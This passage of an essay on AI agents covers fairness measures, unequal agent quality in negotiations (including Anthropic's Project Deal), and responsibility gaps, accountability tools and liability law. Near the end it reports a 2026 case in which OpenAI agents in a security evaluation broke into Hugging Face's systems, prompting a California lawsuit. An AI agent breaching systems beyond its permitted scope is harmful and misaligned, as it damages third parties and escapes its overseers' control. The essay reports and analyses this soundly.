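The review probably exaggerates the contrast, because it selected human-science papers partly for criticising engineers' approaches. In addition, the engineering papers were all reviews of other research. Many acknowledged that fairness depends on context and that statistics don't address the causes of discrimination.

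*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) uses the human-science view to answer the theorem. Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it examines only the moment of decision, a complaint close to the framing trap. A perfect predictor of reoffending would satisfy both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, but a court using it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. Green attributes their higher rate of reoffending to past and present discrimination, so the court would be punishing people for conditions created by injustice.

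Green proposes two other ways for governments to act. They can reduce the disparity before the decision, through better access to education and housing for example, and they can reduce the harm that follows from the decision. For example, several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending.

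In the hiring example, training that raised the number of qualified people in Group B from 20 to 50 would let all the measures match without any change to the agent. Employers could also reduce the harm of rejection by offering paid training to the people they reject, although the mathematical conflict between the measures would remain.

Engineers can reply that measuring a trade-off makes it visible. A manager who chooses by instinct also has some false positive rate for each group, but nobody knows what it is, so nobody can object to it. With an agent, the employer can see the figures of 20% and 5% and has to defend them. Regulators can also examine the choices made in building the agent. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that people decide what an algorithm predicts, what information it uses and which past cases it learns from.

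Green answers that such measurements compare only the options within a given decision. A risk score helps a judge choose between release and detention, but it may distract people from asking whether so many should be detained at all. This is a good reason not to stop at measurement, but measurement is still needed. An employer with a post to fill this month can't wait for schools to improve, and has to choose among the people who have applied. Reformers also need to know the base rates to tell whether their reforms are working.

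Green accepts formal measures of fairness where neither the data nor the decision reflects a social hierarchy, and also sees uses for algorithms outside the decision itself. Several American states use them to clear old criminal records faster. An unchanged hiring agent would then find fewer convictions to count against applicants.

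## Fairness between people whose agents differ in quality

Even if every agent treats people properly, some people will do worse than others because their agents are not as good. Suppose the sawmill now has an agent too, but a cheaper one than the furniture company's. The sawmill would lose money on a load of timber if it sold for less than $400, and the company would buy elsewhere rather than pay more than $500. Any price in between benefits both. Two equally good agents might settle on $450, but these two settle on $420. Neither agent lies or disobeys, and the sawmill still makes $20, but it might have made $50 with an agent as good as the company's.

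*Regulating AI Agents* distinguishes this problem from unfair treatment by an agent, and says such inequalities are likely to compound because agents keep doing valuable work for whoever has them. For example, a sawmill that gives up $30 on every load has less to spend on a better agent.

### Three kinds of gap

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gaps in availability, quality and quantity. Some people have no agent. Others have one that reasons less well, works more slowly or lacks access to useful tools, such as a database of timber prices. A large company might run a thousand agents that collect quotes from every mill in the country, while each mill runs only one. These gaps can reinforce one another, and two people with identical agents may still get different results if one person is better at using agents.

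Earlier technology also gave some people an advantage, but a spreadsheet only helps the sawmill's owner prepare for a negotiation, while an agent conducts it, often against another agent. Sharp and colleagues compare agents to infrastructure because people may come to need one to get things like jobs, loans and public services. If a benefits office redesigned its application process for agents, a person without an agent would be like someone without a road to town. The comparison supports giving everyone an agent more than it supports giving everyone the same one, since few people think a right to use the roads includes a right to an equally good car.

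### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how agents of unequal quality trade real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting anyone.

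Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which version was real only after a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in their things and exchanged them.

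In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the mean price, which was $20.05; the median was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

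Participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. These averages are weak evidence, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average about 4. Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. If people had no preference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time. But 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, and some may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars.

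The participants were volunteers from one company, probably more comfortable with AI than most people, and the stakes were small. Both models came from the same developer. The agents also chose whom to trade with, so some of the price difference may reflect better searching rather than better bargaining, though that distinction would matter more to a researcher than to someone who got $38 for the bicycle.

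### Model, instructions and time

Other experiments also found that agents differ, but their results conflict on which differences matter. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property in a simulation. Against a strong buyer, weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did, but against a strong seller, weaker buyers paid only 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. These percentages compare average payments in dollars, so they mostly reflect the property deals.

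A stronger model does not always win the larger share, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models created more total value, but a model's developer predicted its share of that value better than its capability did. When top models from different developers met, Google's model captured 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's model captured only 27% as a seller, although it was highly capable. The most influential factor in the experiment was how patient each agent was instructed to be, which the principal can choose.

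The quality of the instructions may matter even more. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Results varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves and depended on who had written the instructions. Using a better model made little difference. The paper calls the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency".

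In Project Deal, by contrast, the model affected outcomes, and instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. This is probably because Anthropic turned a short interview with each person into instructions, while the car traders wrote their own strategies in full and could test them repeatedly. If so, a good interview could be a simple technical way to help people who are less fluent at instructing agents.

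Having time to supervise an agent is another advantage. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that could consult a user, played by a language model, with agents that had the same user's preferences in writing. Access to the user raised payouts by 13.7% on average, and a conversation only at the start produced about half that gain. The gains disappeared in two games where players could benefit by trading items they valued differently. So people who can't answer their agent's messages at work may lose the most in negotiations over price.

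### When a worse deal is unfair

Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unfair if it comes from luck rather than from people's own choices. By that standard, the price differences in Project Deal were unfair, because chance determined who got Haiku. The sawmill's complaint is stronger if it couldn't afford a better agent than if it preferred to spend the money on a new saw.

Critics make a similar complaint about lawyers. Higgins (2022), reviewing Frederick Wilmot-Smith's *Equal Justice*, describes how a private market in legal services makes the outcome of a case depend on arbitrary factors such as wealth. But wealth also determines who can buy a faster truck or a better location. A luck egalitarian who objects only to unequal agents needs a further reason to single them out.

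Sufficientarians accept inequality as long as everyone has enough. In their review of the same book, Gilles and Friedman ask whether unequal legal resources do any harm beyond leaving the poor with too little. A sufficientarian could say that the sawmill has no complaint as long as its agent is good enough to get it a reasonable profit. But in a contest, how good an agent must be depends on the opponent. An agent that won the sawmill $50 a load last year may win only $20 after the company upgrades its own agent, even though the sawmill's agent is no worse.

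A procedural view judges a result by how it came about. The sawmill agreed to $420 without fraud or threats, so on a simple version of this view the price is fair. But some procedures are supposed to reach a result that is right for independent reasons. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and it sometimes fails. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* calls this "imperfect procedural justice", and *Leveling Down Legal Resources* explains that critics of unequal legal representation rely on the idea. *Undercutting Justice* (Agmon 2020) notes that people defend adversarial trials by arguing that competition between the two sides helps uncover the truth. That defence is much weaker if one side can afford a better lawyer.

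No single price between $400 and $500 is the correct one for the timber, so a better agent can't cause the parties to miss it. The comparison with lawyers is therefore weak for ordinary haggling, but strong when agents argue about an insurance claim, a tax bill or a disability benefit, where someone may be entitled to a particular answer. Sharp and colleagues warn that wealthy people could use premium agents to get better results from health and legal systems.

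They also point out that societies already tolerate large inequalities in legal and financial advice, and ask whether agents should have to meet a stricter standard. One might be justified because a shortage is harder to excuse when someone could end it cheaply. A good lawyer has only so many hours, while a developer can let another person use a good model for the cost of running it. On the other hand, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and assistants. The sawmill may be worse off than the company but still much better off than when its owner negotiated alone after a day's work.

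### Four remedies

Each of the main remedies involves some engineering, but most also need an authority, such as a government or the operator of a marketplace.

| Remedy | Engineers' part | Authority's part |
|---|---|---|
| A better cheap model | Improve the model or the software around it | None, if a vendor can profit from selling it |
| Disclosure of agent quality | Design and run the tests | Require testing and punish false claims |
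| Limits on haggling | Build the limits into a marketplace | Choose them and stop traders from avoiding them |
| Public provision | Build and maintain the agent | Pay for it and decide how good it should be |

There is good evidence that engineers can improve weak negotiating agents. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models extra software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. When two copies of the same model negotiated over a job, the software raised their share of the possible joint gains from 75% to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 97% for GPT-5. Weaker models also caught up in contests against other models, although GPT-5 remained strong in haggling over a single price. The stronger models had the same software, so narrowing the gap doesn't require withholding improvements from people with expensive agents. This remedy could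 satisfy a sufficientarian, who wants everyone to have a good enough agent, but it would not stop a company from running more agents or supervising them more closely.

Disclosure would tell people that their agents are weak, which they don't seem to notice on their own. A marketplace could test and label each agent or, as Pattison and colleagues mention, match agents of similar ability. But Liang and Xu's results suggest that a single label would be misleading, since the same model can do well as a buyer and less well as a seller. Knowing that its agent is weak also helps the sawmill only if it can afford another agent or find another customer. Matching could hurt the sawmill by keeping it away from large companies, the customers most likely to have strong agents.

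Limits on haggling act more directly on the cause. If the sawmill had to post one price for everyone, the company's agent could not bargain it down. But a posted price gives the seller more control, and a buyer with few alternatives might pay $500. Alternatively, both agents could report their limits in confidence to software that sets the price at the midpoint. If the sawmill's agent honestly reported $400 and the company's agent honestly reported $500, the price would be $450. If the sawmill's agent reported $440 instead, the price would rise to $470, but if the company's agent also misreported its limit, as $430, there would be no deal.

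A marketplace could also start every negotiation from a standard reference price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agents' final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, and that telling an agent what the other side wanted did not reliably get it a better deal. A common starting point might therefore help weak agents more than extra information would. Whoever set the reference price would strongly influence who gained.

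A neutral AI system can help both sides without making their shares more equal. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) paired people to negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed on a deal, a language model interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised version, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Pairs adopted 87% of the proposals and were more satisfied than pairs without this help. But the proposals mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price. For the sawmill, such a system might arrange a more convenient delivery date but probably wouldn't change the price to $450.

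Public provision would help people who can't pay. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen could be entitled to a basic level of help from agents, through either a public agent or a subsidy for private ones. *Private Again* (2026) makes a related proposal for agents that protect people from discrimination by hiding their identities. It compares the proposal to free internet access in public libraries and to *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court required states to provide a lawyer to any defendant who faced serious charges and couldn't afford one.

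But a public agent would guarantee only a minimum, because wealthier people could still buy a better one. Wilmot-Smith faces the same problem with lawyers. According to a review from Middle Temple, one of London's professional associations for barristers, he argues that the state could give both sides equal resources only by forbidding people from hiring lawyers outside the public system. A similar rule for all agents would be drastic, and Sharp and colleagues warn that capping the power of agents could hold back innovation. A narrower rule seems more defensible. An insurance tribunal, for example, exists to find the right answer, so it could give both sides the same agent.

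### Conflict between equal agents

Giving everyone equally good agents would not remove conflict over price. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in a column in Gulf Times, contrasts AI that advises people with autonomous AI that acts for them. Two companies can both benefit from a trade, he argues, and still be in conflict over the price. Most people don't have the nerve or the desire to refuse every compromise, but a developer could train an agent to do so. At first, only some companies would have such agents, but Acemoglu thinks the result "would not be any better" if everyone had them, because the agents would push each dispute to the edge of breakdown. He compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

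The timber deal can illustrate his argument. It creates $100 of gains, and suppose each agent can either compromise or hold out for $70.

| | Company's agent compromises | Company's agent holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Sawmill's agent compromises | $50 each | Sawmill $30, company $70 |
| Sawmill's agent holds out | Sawmill $70, company $30 | No deal |

Each agent earns more by doing the opposite of the other, holding out if the other compromises and compromising if it holds out. It is therefore stable for the company's agent to always hold out and the sawmill's to always compromise, or the reverse. In the only stable outcome that treats them alike, each agent holds out 40% of the time. Both choices then earn an average of $42, so neither side can gain by changing its policy. But both agents hold out in 16% of negotiations (0.4 × 0.4), and those deals are lost. Although the agents are equally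 good and make no mistakes, each side earns $8 less on average than if both always compromised.

Reliability can even make holding out more effective. The sawmill knows that a human buyer who calls $430 her final offer may still agree to pay more. If it knows that the company's agent has a limit of $430 and always follows instructions, the sawmill has no reason to wait for a better offer.

Current agents do not usually behave this way. The agents in Liang and Xu's study reached agreement 98.9% of the time, though they took about three rounds on average rather than the 1.25 predicted by theory. But nobody had trained them to refuse compromise, so the study does not test Acemoglu's prediction.

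Acemoglu prefers AI advisers to autonomous agents because a person would still decide whether to be uncompromising. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Participants preferred the adviser to the autonomous agent, by 44% to 19%. But only access to the autonomous agent significantly increased the groups' total gains, partly because people with advisers often changed or ignored good suggestions. When someone used the autonomous agent, players without help also gained, by 21.6%. So keeping people in charge does not always lead to more cooperation, though this game rewarded finding trades that suited both sides, and its agents were not trained to be uncompromising.

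Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose using a mediator to change the incentives. In the timber game, a mediator could bargain for any side that joined, compromising if both joined and holding out if only one did. A company that stayed outside could then get at most $30, compared with $50 if it joined, so neither side would have a reason to leave. Engineers could build this mediator, but they could not show that an equal split is right. A company that expects to get $70 by holding out would have good reason to oppose the mediator.

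## Who answers for what an agent does

The sawmill's owner could at least have refused to sell at $420. People have less choice when someone else's agent makes a decision about them. Suppose the sawmill asks its bank to lend it $60,000 for a new saw. The bank has told its lending agent to keep losses on small-business loans below 2%, and the agent refuses the loan because the sawmill sells mostly to one customer. A banker at the local branch who had no part in the decision tells the owner. Without the saw, the mill loses a large order, and a year later its accounts show that it could easily have repaid the loan. The agent did what the bank asked, but the owner wants to know who is responsible.

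"Responsible" can mean at least four things.

- Causal responsibility: a person or thing helped to bring something about. The agent's refusal did so here, and so did the bank's 2% limit.
- Blameworthiness: a person did wrong and has no good excuse. A manager might be blameworthy for setting the limit without asking which borrowers it would exclude.
- Legal liability: the law requires a person or organisation to pay compensation or accept a penalty.
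- Accountability: an actor has to answer to someone else for its conduct.

Causing harm, being to blame for it and having to pay for it can each apply without the others. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but isn't to blame for it, and her insurer may still have to pay.

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The forum is the party that judges, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must have some obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman publishes a critical finding and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

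Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency, because an organisation can publish information that nobody in particular has to examine. He also distinguishes accountability from consultation, which happens before a decision rather than after it. The bank could publish its lending rules and invite comments on them without being accountable to the sawmill. To hold the bank accountable, the sawmill's owner needs a forum that will take up the complaint.

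### Harms with nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
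2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible for its normal use and the manufacturer for any departure from the manual.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control its particular actions.
4. Some of these actions do harm.
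5. So there are harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but not that any particular journey will go well. The lift learns by trial and error, so an engineer could not remove all its errors without also stopping it from learning.

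Matthias knew that accidents with no one to blame were nothing new. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. He was worried because he expected learning machines to make such cases common. He didn't think people would give up these machines, and he thought supervision was often impossible because the machine has more information or works faster than its supervisor.

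Most current agents do not change their underlying model while they work, so the third step no longer describes them exactly. But nobody wrote the rules that such a model learned in training, and its particular actions are still hard to predict. The argument has a more serious weakness, which is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular instance. A dog's owner can't predict whom the dog will bite, but we may still blame her for letting it run loose in a playground.

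### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) makes a similar point with an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks. She can't predict what it will do, but if it injures bystanders, she is to blame because she was careless. Responsibility gaps can therefore occur only when everyone involved took proper care and meant no harm. Königs doesn't deny that such cases exist, but says that people who worry about them haven't explained when they arise.

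Königs also asks why responsibility gaps would matter. A common worry is that people who can't be blamed will stop being careful. But if gaps arise only when people have been careful, careless people can still fairly face blame, claims for damages and punishment. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even when they don't deserve blame for it.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is partly a dispute about the word "gap", and Königs could describe the same cases without it. In practice, though, blame deters careless people only if someone can show they were careless, which is hard when a dozen companies have each supplied part of an agent. Königs deliberately leaves out this "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute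 to an outcome that no single person seems responsible.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps, and that bureaucracies and corporations can produce such gaps without any learning machine.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An avoidable crash that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
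| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

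The banker who can't explain the refusal to the sawmill's owner is in the same position as the doctor. Better explanations from the software might help both, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that new technical or legal tools are enough. A new liability rule, for example, might compensate victims without giving engineers any time to discuss what their product is for. They propose designing whole organisations, as well as machines, so that the results respond to the relevant human reasons and people can play their part.

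The legal scholar John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) concerns choices in which every option breaks a moral obligation, as when two patients need the only ventilator. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by choosing and living with the guilt. Passing the choice on usually moves the distress to another person. A machine presumably feels none, so delegating to it could spare everyone that distress, provided people accept that nobody is to blame for the result. Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable.

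The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it would leave a moral stain, and compares delegation to sending a dispute to an arbitrator. Another objection is that companies would use machines to disguise choices they ought to answer for. Danaher agrees this is a danger, and says an organisation should first discuss openly whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits of delegating it outweigh the drawbacks.

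This answer gives up blame but keeps much of accountability. Nobody has to feel guilty about the patient who did not get the ventilator, but the managers still have to explain why they let a machine choose. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) disagrees more deeply, arguing that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if experts agree that the machine decided correctly. That would rule out delegating the ventilator decision, one of Danaher's clearest cases, though perhaps not decisions about business loans.

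A hospital director might try to close the responsibility gap by announcing in advance that she takes responsibility for whatever the machine does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether such a declaration could work. The declaration could plausibly give her a duty to explain the result or pay for it, but it is harder to see how it could make her deserve blame for something she could not prevent.

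### What reliability does to the gap

Reliability seems to remove much of Matthias's problem. A predictable agent gives its principal the foresight that Matthias thought learning machines took away, and an agent that always follows instructions leaves much of the control with whoever gives them. The bank may not have known that its agent would mark down borrowers that depend on one customer, but it could have known that a 2% limit on losses would exclude some sound businesses. If anyone deserves blame for excluding them, it is the people who chose the limit.

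But reliability can also make people pay less attention. Suppose a reviewer at the bank checks 50 of an agent's decisions a day. If one decision in 20 is wrong, she sees two or three mistakes a day and has reason to keep looking. If one in 10,000 is wrong, she sees a mistake about once in 200 working days, and by then she may be approving everything out of habit.

Aviation offers evidence of this effect. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that their skills decline with disuse. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and the plane crashed less than five minutes after the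 sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish notes that automation has still made flying much safer overall.

Even a perfectly reliable agent, which would never hand over control in an emergency of its own making, needs someone to notice when its instructions are bad. If the bank's managers stop reading refusals because the agent never breaks a rule, they may not discover how many sound businesses they are turning away. Reliability would then have narrowed the gap in culpability but widened the gap in active responsibility.

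Engineers could help by having the agent approve a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse, so that the bank could learn how many of those borrowers repay. The bank would probably lose some money on the experiment, so its managers would have to want the answer enough to accept the loss.

### People who take the blame

When an automated system fails, people may blame someone who had little control over what happened. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and ran it.

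One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. American coverage of Flight 447 also focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

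Elish does not deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error, not that of designers or managers. She also gives a case in which the operator escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The accidents became public only after months of investigation had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong.

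Her cases can't show how common this is, but experiments suggest that it doesn't depend on newspapers. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people read about a two-member loan team that had done something wrong, from a filing error to discrimination. Nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being that member, rating their own responsibility at 48 to 59 points alongside an AI and 41 to 48 alongside a person.

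Participants seemed to reason that the AI had less freedom to act. Shifting some blame towards the person may be sensible, since software can't deserve blame as a colleague can. But Nyilasy and colleagues gave participants no reason to think the person had done anything wrong. The stories were also hypothetical, and people might defend themselves harder if their jobs were at risk.

Workers who deal with such systems describe a milder version of the problem. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they used at work. Six were doctors, who received suggestions from the software and made the final decision themselves. Five worked in finance and had to tell customers about loan decisions that an automated system had made. The other five had jobs where software assigned shifts or made recommendations that people were expected to follow.

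The finance workers most clearly faced what Lee and colleagues call "accountability-authority asymmetry", where a worker has to answer for a decision the system made. They needed reasons they could repeat to a customer and alternatives they could offer. Doctors wanted help checking a suggestion, while workers directed by software wanted to inspect and challenge its patterns over time. The study had too few interviews to establish how common these problems are, and some of the systems followed fixed rules rather than acting as agents.

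The person affected by a decision may never hear the system's reasons. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which draws on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, reports that employees rarely pass on an AI system's output unchanged. The sawmill's owner might therefore spend weeks disputing a reason that the banker supplied to make the refusal sound sensible.

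Jenkins and colleagues say that for a person's oversight to be effective, an organisation must give her the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for passing problems on. The banker in the example has none of these. Giving her an "approve" button would make matters worse if she had no time to use it properly. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* points out that a record of human approval doesn't show whether approving was the only practical option.

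### Identifiers, logs and permissions

Several technical measures could make it easier to trace what an agent did and for whom. An action log records an agent's steps, such as which data it read, which tools it used and what it decided. Like a car's number plate, an agent identifier lets others recognise the agent and, if a register exists, find out who is behind it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding proof of permission by extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. A seller could then check that a purchasing agent acts for the furniture company and may spend up to $10,000. If the agent spent $15,000, the third credential would show that it had exceeded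 its authority.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) places such tools in a larger set of shared systems outside the agents. Some connect an agent's actions to a person or company, others shape how agents interact, and others detect and repair harm. A rollback tool, for example, could cancel a mistaken order, which would help the person harmed by the mistake but would not penalize whoever caused it.

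These measures supply some parts of Bovens's definition much better than others.

| Part of accountability | What technical measures can supply | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | Identifiers that lead to the company behind an agent | A body that will hear the sawmill's complaint |
| An obligation to explain | Nothing by themselves | A law, contract or professional rule |
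| An explanation and justification | Logs of what the agent did and records of what its principal allowed | The bank's reasons for choosing the 2% limit |
| Questions from the forum | Searchable logs, and software for rerunning a case | A right to see the logs, and people who understand them |
| A judgment | An automatic check of whether the agent exceeded its permissions | A standard for judging the permissions themselves |
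| Possible consequences | Cancelling an agent's credentials or reversing its actions | Compensation, a fine or an order to change the policy |

In the sawmill's case, all the measures could work perfectly. The identifier would lead to the bank, the delegation record would show that the agent had authority to refuse loans, and the log would show that it refused because of the sawmill's dependence on one customer. The bank could then reply that everything was in order. The owner would know much more, but would still need someone to judge whether the bank's policy was acceptable.

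Engineers could build some of the missing parts into a marketplace. Its operator could require every company to answer complaints and suspend the agents of those that did not. This would be accountability by Bovens's definition, with the operator as the forum. But the operator would make and enforce the rules, much as a court does, while earning fees from the companies it judged, so the sawmill might reasonably prefer a more independent forum.

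Good records can also threaten privacy. Investigating a medical agent's mistake may require a log full of intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the logging that protects people is itself a form of surveillance. They suggest measures such as layering logs so that a regulator can see more than a software supplier, and keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident. Engineers can build these controls, but deciding who may see what requires a judgment about how much privacy to give up for accountability.

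The company that has to explain an agent's decision may also lack the logs it needs, because an agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's database. A contract could require the other companies to share their logs. An outsider such as the sawmill has no contract with any of them, so a duty to share logs with it would probably have to come from the law.

### What the law supplies

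A court can demand evidence, judge a company's conduct and order it to pay. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2026 that firms cannot avoid responsibility by blaming their agents, and Britain's CMA takes the same position in its guidance on consumer law. A bank would therefore have to answer for a lending agent that broke the law, but this principle does not help the sawmill if the refusal was lawful.

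How much developers should answer for is less settled. The AI LEAD Act, a bill which US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Such liability gives developers a reason to take care even when they never deal with the people their systems harm. It could also discourage them from selling to small firms that might misuse an agent, unless courts placed enough of the liability on the deployer.

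A California case may test how courts treat foresight. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The allegation resembles Königs's answer to Matthias, because a company can be careless about a risk even if it can't predict each step its agents will take. But those agents were not reliable in the sense assumed here. With a reliable agent, the developer would have fewer accidents to answer for, and more attention would fall on what the principal asked the agent to do.

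The European Union relies less on proof of carelessness under its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, can count as a product, as Jenkins and colleagues note. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it was sold, so a manufacturer can't escape liability simply because the product learned.

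The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good logs. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. But the directive still leaves something like Matthias's gap, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. National law can remove this defence.

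None of this would help the sawmill. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a missed order. The lending agent also was not defective, because it did what the bank wanted without endangering anyone. Rules about unsafe products help less as agents become more reliable, because more of the remaining harm comes from what principals choose to use the agents for.

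When nobody is at fault, a shared fund could pay the victims, as Danaher suggests for unexpected harm from delegated choices. If agents caused $2 million of such losses a year among the customers of 10,000 companies, an annual levy of $200 per company would cover them. Raising the levy with the number of claims against a company would give it a reason to be more careful, which an equal levy would not. The fund's managers would need reliable logs to decide which claims to pay, and the authority to make companies join.

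Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. He no longer treats the gap as mainly a problem about machines. A fine that would force the sawmill to close, for example, might cost its bank less than changing the lending policy.

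## Whether faithful agents concentrate power

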